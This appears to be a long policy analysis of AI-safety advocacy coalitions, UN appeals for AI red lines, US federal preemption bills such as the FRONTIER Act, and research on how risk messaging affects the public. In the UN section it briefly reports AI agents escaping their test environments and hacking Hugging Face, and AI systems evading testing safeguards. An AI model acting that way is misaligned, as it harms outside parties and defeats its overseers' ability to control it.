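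The United States is a large obstacle. At the same General Assembly, it rejected any push to regulate AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the US representative told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". It also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. On 24 November the head of the UN was still asking for safeguards and gave governments another year to establish them, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

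Even so, governments now pay far more attention to the subject. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. The Security Council also held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The campaign's organisers cite six workshops in five countries and talks with diplomats from more than 20 countries. One of those countries, Canada, signed the leaders' appeal. In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, used the campaign's language when he asked for international red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

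The campaign probably helped some governments decide what to ask for, but it did much less to motivate them. The leaders justified their position by citing AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The UN's scientific panel had just described one such case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) also credits incidents and warnings from company insiders for the attention at the UN. Türk may not have taken the phrase "red lines" from this call either, since rights groups in Brussels had used it for AI since at least 2021.

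### From one sentence to 33 principles

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. The first signatories included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Yoshua Bengio.

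No major AI-producing country has adopted the ban. Its clearest influence is on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the same institute organised five months later. One of its principles repeats the demand almost exactly, except that scientists need only agree that superintelligence "can be done safely". That is slightly easier to satisfy, since a company might show that something can be done safely without showing that it will be.

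The institute drew up the declaration with a deliberately mixed group. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes about 90 people gathering at a hotel in New Orleans in January 2026 without knowing who else would be there. They included church leaders, conservative academics and union officials. The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry, because they had seen companies dominate earlier meetings. The institute's 2017 principles, by contrast, had won support from Altman, Musk and Google staff. At least 94% of the attendees in New Orleans approved each item in the new declaration.

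Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen she took part because she thought lawmakers would feel more pressure on child safety from several unions, religious groups and some people on the other side of politics than from her union alone. It is not yet clear that lawmakers have felt more pressure. Nguyen found the next steps uncertain, and the institute cannot campaign for candidates because it is a charity. The institute's $8 million advertising campaign on the same theme had started a month before the declaration came out.

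### Do shorter texts draw wider support?

The Pro-Human declaration has around three times as many signers as the red lines call, both people and organisations, although it is nearly five times as long and has been open for about five months less. Both campaigns restrict signing to organisations and prominent individuals, so the comparison is reasonably fair. It counts against the plausible idea that a short text is easier to sign because it contains less to object to.

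Comparing statements open to the public gives the opposite result. The 30-word superintelligence statement attracted more than three times as many signatories as the 600-word pause letter. But many more people were using AI and worrying about it by October 2025, when the superintelligence statement came out, and that might explain the difference even if length had no effect.

Breadth of support is also hard to judge from the numbers. It seems to have depended more on whom the organisers approached than on how much they wrote. The extinction statement is the shortest text in the table, yet its best-known signers were scientists and technology executives. The superintelligence statement is almost as short, and its signers ranged from Bannon to Rice. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio signed both that statement and the much longer declaration, according to the institute's lists and Hardin. The declaration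 was also signed by hundreds of organisations, including unions and churches.

A long text can attract many signers if signing does not mean accepting all of it. The version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dated to the New Orleans meeting states that its signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. A rough calculation suggests why that phrase was useful. If each of the 90 people in New Orleans had a 94% chance of accepting each of the 33 principles, independently of the others, each person would have had about a 13% chance (0.94³³) of accepting them all. Only about 12 people could then have honestly endorsed the full text.

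The real number would have been higher, because 94% is the figure for the least popular item, and because someone who dislikes one principle probably dislikes similar ones, so fewer people would have accounted for the objections. But the declaration would still have lost some signers under a strict reading.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In a supplement, it supported "the spirit" of the principles and added eight demands of its own, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. A legislator cannot tell from the signature alone which of the declaration's 33 principles the institute would fight for.

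A longer statement can even help attract signatories. A union can sign because of the principle on shared prosperity, a church because of the one on family and a safety group because of the one on an off-switch, and each may tolerate the rest. The same kind of bargain put a public computing cluster into SB 1047, though adding a principle to a statement requires no funding.

### What does wide support cost?

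A statement can cover another subject with little loss of support, but it loses more when it adds an obligation for someone in particular. Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement but not the red lines call, although a few senior people at their companies did sign the call. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* identifies the call's demand for binding rules as the crucial difference.

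The same demand did not put off rights advocates. The red lines call mentions unemployment, the manipulation of children and human rights violations, so it gave them more reason to sign than a sentence about extinction had. Specific content can therefore attract some supporters while putting off others. For advocates who want a law, losing the companies may be worth it, since the companies would oppose a strict bill anyway.

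The campaign's later work suggests that turning a broad appeal into rules could still leave out some supporters' concerns. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up in every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The list does not include discrimination, or two of the organisers' own published examples, mass surveillance and social scoring. Rights groups had a similar experience with the EU's code of practice.

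The statement on self-improvement is the organisers' most specific text. It calls for an authority that can enforce safety requirements, auditors who can publish their findings independently, and public investigation of serious incidents. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed it, most of them safety or AI governance groups, compared with over 90 for the red lines call. It had been open for only four days, so the gap means little. But no former presidents or press-freedom groups had signed, and they had given the red lines call much of its breadth.

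A specific text can still draw signers from around the world if it covers only one subject. The children's coalition in Geneva asked for ten concrete measures, and more than 50 organisations and experts backed it, including Amnesty International and Save the Children, with supporters on every continent. The coalition was not very broad, though. Most of its supporters already cared about children's rights, so they had fewer differences to settle.

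Governments and companies make similar bargains. Six governments, ten companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft) and four civil-society organisations had signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) when it was published on 9 November. The companies committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and to independent evaluation, which is more than they accepted at Bletchley. The commitments cover testing and risk management but do not include an agreed list of prohibitions. The civil-society signers were three safety organisations and a French foreign policy institute, with no union or rights group.

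Nine days later, in its statement on Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers, over 1,000 within a week by the organisers' count, ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. As when groups jointly oppose a bill, people with such different aims can agree that one company's conduct does not match its warnings. They would have trouble agreeing on what Anthropic should do next, since only some would like it to slow down.

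## Can one joint position survive bargaining in Congress?

Advocates can keep a joint position most easily when nobody is offering them anything. In 2025, groups with very different aims helped defeat a plan to stop states from regulating AI, and they did not have to agree on a replacement. In 2026, Congress and the White House began making offers, and groups that had opposed preemption together disagreed about them. Twenty organisations signed a list of minimum demands that September, but by early December no federal bill on frontier models had come close enough to passing to test whether they would stick to it.

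### The vote against the moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the clause into a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the clause. Seventeen Republican governors, some 260 state legislators and more than 100 organisations also objected.

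Just before the vote, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians. The ban would last five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on copying a person's voice or likeness, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Advocates complained that this condition could cancel the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day, saying Congress should first pass federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

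Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. After the compromise collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the clause, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. A few months later, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and when that failed, the president issued his executive order against state AI laws.

The opponents could work together because each had different state laws or bills to protect. A parents' group wanted to save rules on chatbots, a civil rights group wanted to save rules on hiring software, and a safety group wanted to save the frontier AI bills then moving through California and New York. None of them had to say which mattered most, but they would have had to if Congress had written a federal replacement, because it would have had to decide which harms to cover, who would enforce the rules and what states could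 still do.

Groups can be much more likely to unite against a proposal than to agree on joint text. In the earlier calculation, six groups that each had a 70% chance of accepting a clause agreed on only about 12% of clauses. If each has a 95% chance of opposing a blanket ban on state laws, all six will oppose it about 74% of the time. The rules of Congress also help opponents, who can win by removing a clause or letting a bill run out of time.

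### A federal law in exchange for state laws

The first detailed offer came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people and companies use the models.

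In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, much as they do under California's law. They could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft would require a form of third-party audit and forbid retaliation against whistleblowers. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines and that only a law written by both parties would outlast a change of government.

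Accounts differ on what would have happened to the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override them. But Trahan's office listed all three as laws that the draft would "federalize", and Roll Call found no distinction in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules alongside the US attorney general, according to a list of questions and answers from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). But Congress would have set those rules, and state legislatures could not have made them stricter.

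Advocates rejected the draft almost unanimously. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal standards a ceiling on state laws rather than a floor. ARI had already begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

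These critics opposed the draft for different reasons. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* that it did nothing about discrimination, fraud, deepfakes or AI companions. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it would preempt so many state laws. A narrower preemption clause could therefore win Bullock's support without addressing most of Public Citizen's complaints.

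### An offer aimed at some of the groups

The White House was meanwhile negotiating a different exchange with senators, according to an Axios report relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The package would combine a three-year block on state AI laws with the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and a federal age-verification requirement. Blackburn, who had walked away from Cruz's compromise a year earlier, was leading the work on the text.

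The Kids Online Safety Act would make online platforms take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms, and many parents' and child-safety groups had campaigned for it for years. The NO FAKES Act would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness, which actors and musicians had been asking for. AI safety groups and civil rights groups would get nothing comparable and would lose state laws they cared about. Free-speech groups objected to the package, and the online-safety laws made it even less acceptable to them.

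An offer like this can split a coalition. Suppose a child-safety group, a civil rights group and a safety group all oppose a bill in Congress that would preempt current state laws. Each group values those laws at 10 points and would be left with 2 if the bill passed. The bill fails if all three hold out, but an endorsement from any one of them would give wavering legislators enough political cover to pass it.

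To compensate every group, the sponsor would have to give each one more than 8 points, or more than 24 in total. The sponsor gives up far less by offering 9 points to the child-safety group alone. That group accepts because it ends up with 11 points instead of 10, while the other two fall to 2 each. The coalition's total drops from 30 to 15, even though the child-safety group has served its own supporters well.

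A still smaller offer can win over a member if the members distrust one another. Let *p* be the chance that some other member will take a deal. A member that holds out can expect 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* points, or 10 − 8*p*. A member that accepts an offer worth *x* gets 2 + *x*, so it gains by accepting if *x* is greater than 8(1 − *p*).

Now suppose the members have publicly promised to oppose any bill below an agreed minimum, and that a group that breaks the promise loses 5 points' worth of trust and future help.

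| Chance that another member takes a deal | Offer needed without a promise | Offer needed with a promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 13 |
| 25% | 6 | 11 |
| 50% | 4 | 9 |
| 75% | 2 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 5.8 |

A group that thinks a sell-out by another group is almost certain will settle for very little, because it expects to lose the state laws anyway. A promise not to sell out gives a group more to lose by defecting and reassures the others. If it lowers the others' estimate of the chance of a sell-out from 50% to 25%, the offer needed to win one of them over rises from 4 points to 11. The sponsor might then do better to improve the bill for everyone, or give up.

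The promise also has a drawback. With no fear of a sell-out, the child-safety group would turn down an offer worth 12 points, 4 more than it gets from the state laws. It has little reason to make that sacrifice unless its allies do something in return, such as lobbying for the Kids Online Safety Act as a separate bill. The 5-point penalty also works only if everyone can tell when a member has broken its word. If the agreed minimum is vague, a group can take the offer and claim that it kept the promise.

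The example probably gives one group too much power. Congress can ignore an endorsement, and a sponsor may not be able to deliver what they offer. Blackburn's 2025 reversal shows that a side offer can fail because it is too weak, but the White House's 2026 package came much closer to what she had said Congress should do first.

### A narrower bill divides the critics

Obernolte and Trahan revised their draft for seven weeks and introduced its frontier part in July as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how much they changed it. The bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers about transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk, but would let them keep laws that protect minors, regulate how people use AI, or apply to businesses in general.

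The federal rules became stricter. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to their unredacted records. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use for up to 90 days at a time. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

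This changed some groups' positions. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached too far. It endorsed the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Her office also collected praise from others in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Bullock, who had thought the June draft harmful on balance, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The conservative Alliance for a Better Future welcomed it as a serious step forward. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found it "meaningfully better" but thought important issues remained.

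A sponsor's press release naturally leaves out hostile reactions, and ARI was less satisfied. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson acknowledged that the sponsors had dealt with some concerns but objected that preemption would begin at once, while the private verification market would take years to develop. He also pointed out that the preemption clause, which the sponsors had narrowed from the broad June version, no longer had an end date.

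Carson's other main complaint was that the bill would let companies make the initial decision on whether to release a dangerous model. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A verifier would review that judgement for the largest companies, and the government could step in if danger was imminent. ARI also criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

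The revision worked partly like the side offer in the example. It protected state laws on privacy, children and consumers, which were Public Knowledge's main concern, but still displaced the frontier laws that safety groups had spent two years winning. A consumer group could accept that exchange while giving up little of its own agenda.

But people working on AI safety disagreed about the bill. Some were among its warmest supporters, and they had good reason to be, since its federal audits and emergency powers went beyond anything in California or New York. They disagreed with ARI about whether those powers were worth giving up the states' right to go further. Two safety groups with the same fears could reasonably disagree on this, depending on how much they trusted the Commerce Department to use its powers.

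The episode also supports keeping separate demands. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill. Politicians often praise the people they consult, but the clause was in fact narrowed, and advocates achieved this within two months without a joint text. They had made similar complaints in separate statements, which let the sponsors see what each group would need.

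### The Senate talks

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on negotiations over a separate Senate bill among Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. These ideas resemble parts of SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed two years earlier.

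The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. Anthropic, many Democrats and the safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry regulate itself.

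Optimism about the talks lasted a few days. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* described concerns from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. By 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterm elections as "essentially shut".

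### Twenty organisations and three demands

That same day, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, published by ARI (2026). The letter is the clearest attempt so far to agree on a shared minimum for federal AI law. The signers described three safeguards as "the minimum threshold that we would expect" and left everything else to be argued about separately.

They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, compulsory independent evaluation of advanced models, and a strong federal minimum, set by Congress, that states could exceed. The table compares these demands with the offers available at the time.

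| | September letter | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Government sets them, and they are binding | Developers write frameworks that must meet federal minimum requirements | A duty of care, with details undecided |
| Evaluation | Compulsory and independent | Annual audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Negotiators disagreed about who would test |
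| State laws | States may go further than Congress | States may not add rules on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports | Congress would override them |

At least seven of the signers were safety groups, including ARI, the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge brought a consumer perspective. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us work on children and young people online, and Common Cause and Issue One work on democracy and political reform. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, also signed. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, signed as an individual.

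This group is broader than the safety organisations could have assembled by themselves, but it includes no union, no church body and none of the large civil rights organisations. The AFL-CIO and the Leadership Conference had signed the Economic Policy Institute's letter against preemption earlier in the year, so they were willing to appear beside the Future of Life Institute. The organisers may not have asked them, or may not have had time to.

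The content gave them less reason to join. The September letter is about catastrophic and possibly existential risk. It mentions whistleblowers and child chatbot rules only as other matters that deserve attention, and it does not mention discrimination, surveillance or jobs. A senator could meet all three demands with a bill that did nothing for a tenant whom an algorithm had wrongly rejected. A civil rights group that joined would have endorsed a bargain over frontier models and gained only the protection of state laws.

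Public Citizen signed even though it had criticised the June draft three months earlier for ignoring discrimination and fraud. This suggests some groups were willing to treat frontier safety as a separate subject and pursue their other demands elsewhere.

### What the letter left open

The signers did not say which models the law should cover, which agency should set the standards or how large the penalties should be. They did not say whether the government should be able to block a release, although senators were discussing this. They also left open whether government staff or private firms should evaluate models, the main dispute in the Senate. A shared floor can leave such matters to its members, and 20 organisations would have taken much longer to settle them.

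The demand about state laws is a more serious problem, because it can be read in two ways. The signers asked Congress to preserve the states' right to pass "additional regulations beyond those set by Congress", which seems to rule out any preemption. They then asked Congress not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards", which suggests they might accept the exchange if the federal standards were stronger.

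At least two signers had already taken the second position or something close to it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists ARI's own minimum conditions for a federal law and accepts narrow preemption if the federal rules are strong enough. Public Knowledge had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding frontier rules. Under the stricter reading of the September letter, both groups would have to oppose a bill that their own statements allowed them to support. Public Knowledge could answer that it had written to the Senate about a Senate bill, but the principle would be the same in either chamber.

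ARI's own paper is also more precise in other ways. It would let the government pause a model's release under fixed rules and have government staff evaluate models until a reliable private market exists. It would limit preemption to functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. A sponsor could tell fairly well from that paper whether a clause would satisfy ARI, but would find it much harder to tell from the joint letter which clause would lose the support of all 20 organisations.

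The signers also did not promise to oppose a bill that fell short. They "strongly urged" senators to include the safeguards. In the bargaining example, a group that made a separate deal would face a small penalty, because it had promised little and could claim that its deal met the terms. The ambiguity probably helped the organisers collect signatures quickly, when senators might have acted within days.

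The letter still has some value as a commitment. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, two of the groups that a package of child-safety laws might have tempted most, both signed a demand to protect state authority. If either later endorsed preemption in exchange for weak federal rules, reporters and former allies could point to its signature.

### Separate letters from the right and the left

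Some of the same advocates also worked with other allies. The conservative group Humans First organised a letter asking President Trump to make testing of frontier models compulsory by executive order. Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight* lists Steve Bannon, Steinhauser and the Future of Life Institute's Jason Van Beek among the signers. The signers compared the audits they wanted with those for aircraft and nuclear technology.

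The Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute also signed the September letter, but Humans First did not. The two organisations could thus ask for mandatory testing alongside Bannon when writing to Trump and alongside Public Citizen when writing to the Senate. The letters' demands were similar enough that neither organisation contradicted itself by signing both. Bannon and Public Citizen never had to agree on a text, or on what states should be allowed to do.

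Trump did not give the conservative groups what they wanted. According to Roll Call, the executive order he signed in early June set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Groups on both sides can easily agree to ask for publication because doing so doesn't commit them to a view of what the framework should contain.

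On the left, Guardrails Action wrote to candidates a few weeks before the midterm elections, warning that politicians who did not commit to safety regulation would face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The September signers made no such threat. Several of them could not have threatened candidates, because American charities may not take part in election campaigns, but they could still have promised to fight a bad bill.

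These letters would have been hard to combine. Conservative signers might lose influence with Trump by joining a threat against Republican candidates, and progressive groups gain little with their own voters from Bannon's endorsement. Writing separately let each side use its own reputation, but a legislator could please one side and ignore the other, because neither had promised to defend the other's demands.

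### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December.

| Proposal | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws, May 2025 | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | The sponsors replaced its frontier provisions with the FRONTIER Act |
| White House trade for online-safety laws, June 2026 | Congress had not enacted it |
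| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Went to committee; Trahan announced an update in November |
| Senate duty of care, September 2026 | Talks stalled |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer proposal, November 2026 | Published as an outline |

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and a second committee also had jurisdiction over it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed at the end of September that their talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session between the election and the new Congress.

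The joint letter probably did not cause the standstill. Cantwell had publicly raised her concerns a week earlier, and Democrats and safety groups were already complaining about self-policing. The election calendar also made the bill harder to pass. Cruz had cancelled a committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. Even without a formal trade, the bill and child-safety legislation were competing for the same committee's time.

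Two rival efforts were under way in the House by late November. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on the 19th and promised the full text later. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced their own plan (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Advocates could soon have to choose between two bipartisan bills on the same subject, which is harder than deciding whether to support a single bill.

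Opponents of preemption were fully united in 2025 and almost fully united against the June 2026 draft. Their unity weakened in July, when Public Knowledge and several safety advocates found a narrower clause acceptable and ARI did not. Those groups united again in September behind a text that avoided the point they had disagreed on. No senator then produced a bill that would have forced them to take a position on that point.

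Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. That gives the 20 organisations a chance to decide, before the next offer, which kinds of preemption they would accept and whether they would all oppose a bill that went further.

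## Do separate campaigns help or hurt one another?

Separate campaigns seem to harm one another less than advocates often fear, at least in public opinion. Warnings about extinction do not appear to make people care less about the harm AI does now. Disruptive protesters mostly damage their own standing, though researchers disagree about whether their moderate allies benefit. The effect on lawmakers is much less certain, because nearly all the evidence comes from surveys of the public.

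### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023, a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public should weigh extreme risks, quotes the editorial and disputes it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee took a similar view to *Nature*'s. The committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

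Some critics add that AI companies want talk of extinction to distract from other harms. As Alexander (2026) summarizes their complaint in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, newspaper coverage of extinction takes space away from plagiarism and water use. He replies that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. That is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but sincere warnings can still displace coverage of other harms.

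In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

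Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
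| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these numbers is negative, though they should all be if extinction stories distracted people. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for three or four to look significant by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After adjustment, the increase in Study 1 was still clear and the decrease in Study 2 was borderline. The decrease did not recur in Study 3, which was larger but had no British participants. In every version, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones.

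The experiments are good evidence about readers but weak evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both kinds of harm ten out of ten, but a legislator who works on biological weapons for an afternoon has less time for tenant screening. Participants also answered right after reading five items, which is very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

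To measure how a campaign affects lawmakers' attention, a researcher needs the number of hearings on each subject as well as the shares, and some idea of how many there would have been without the campaign. The programme at Bletchley shows only the share. Suppose a committee holds five hearings on AI in one year, four on present harms and one on frontier models. After a loud campaign by safety groups, it holds ten the next year, five on each subject. The share for present harms has dropped from 80% to 50%, but rights groups have gained a hearing. If the committee had time for only five hearings and gave three to frontier models, rights groups would have lost two.

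The available search figures count against the idea that safety groups' warnings of extinction captured the public's interest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. These figures don't measure what newspapers printed or what officials read, but they suggest that a present harm did more to raise public interest in regulation than the best-known warnings of catastrophe.

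Publicity about a present harm of AI can increase support for a safety group's demand. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found in experiments that 38% of people who had read about deceptive uses of AI in elections wanted to stop AI development and use completely, compared with 29% of a control group. Learning about one danger seems to make people warier of AI in general, so attention to one camp's issue need not hurt the other camp.

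### Which warnings make people act?

Safety advocates have begun to ask whether they should lead with extinction. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a larger trial that Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran in March 2026. In it, 3,467 British adults read about different harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

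The two tests had similar results on extinction but different results on jobs. They are less informative about the United States, where Congress and the states are writing most of the laws on frontier models. Social Change Lab also proposed American experiments in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, but according to the account of the trial, no representative study of this kind exists in the United States.

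If safety groups take this advice, they could use stories about children or lost jobs to win attention and then ask for a law that covers only frontier models. That would be a different problem for rights groups from the one *Nature* described. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have already passed such laws.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A movement's most extreme groups may make its moderates look reasonable, or they may discredit the whole movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this the radical flank effect. He studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that moderate groups gained support as radical action peaked (Waging Nonviolence, 2022).

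Cause and effect are hard to separate in such a record. Radicals may turn to harsher tactics because the moderates are already succeeding. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by running two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group whose demands and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same.

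The first experiment was about animal rights and the second about the climate. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the other, moderate group on a 100-point scale.

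| First group's demand | Peaceful tactics | Radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Phase out fossil fuels over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all use within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about four points overall, and willingness to act on its behalf by a similar amount. The tactics made the moderates seem less extreme by comparison, so people identified with them more and supported them more. Radical demands made no clear difference to support for the moderates or willingness to act for them. Support for the wider cause did not fall.

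In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's tactics reduced its own support by about one point, and its far-reaching demands reduced it by almost two. Those demands did not increase support for the moderates.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favours a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast, and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same.

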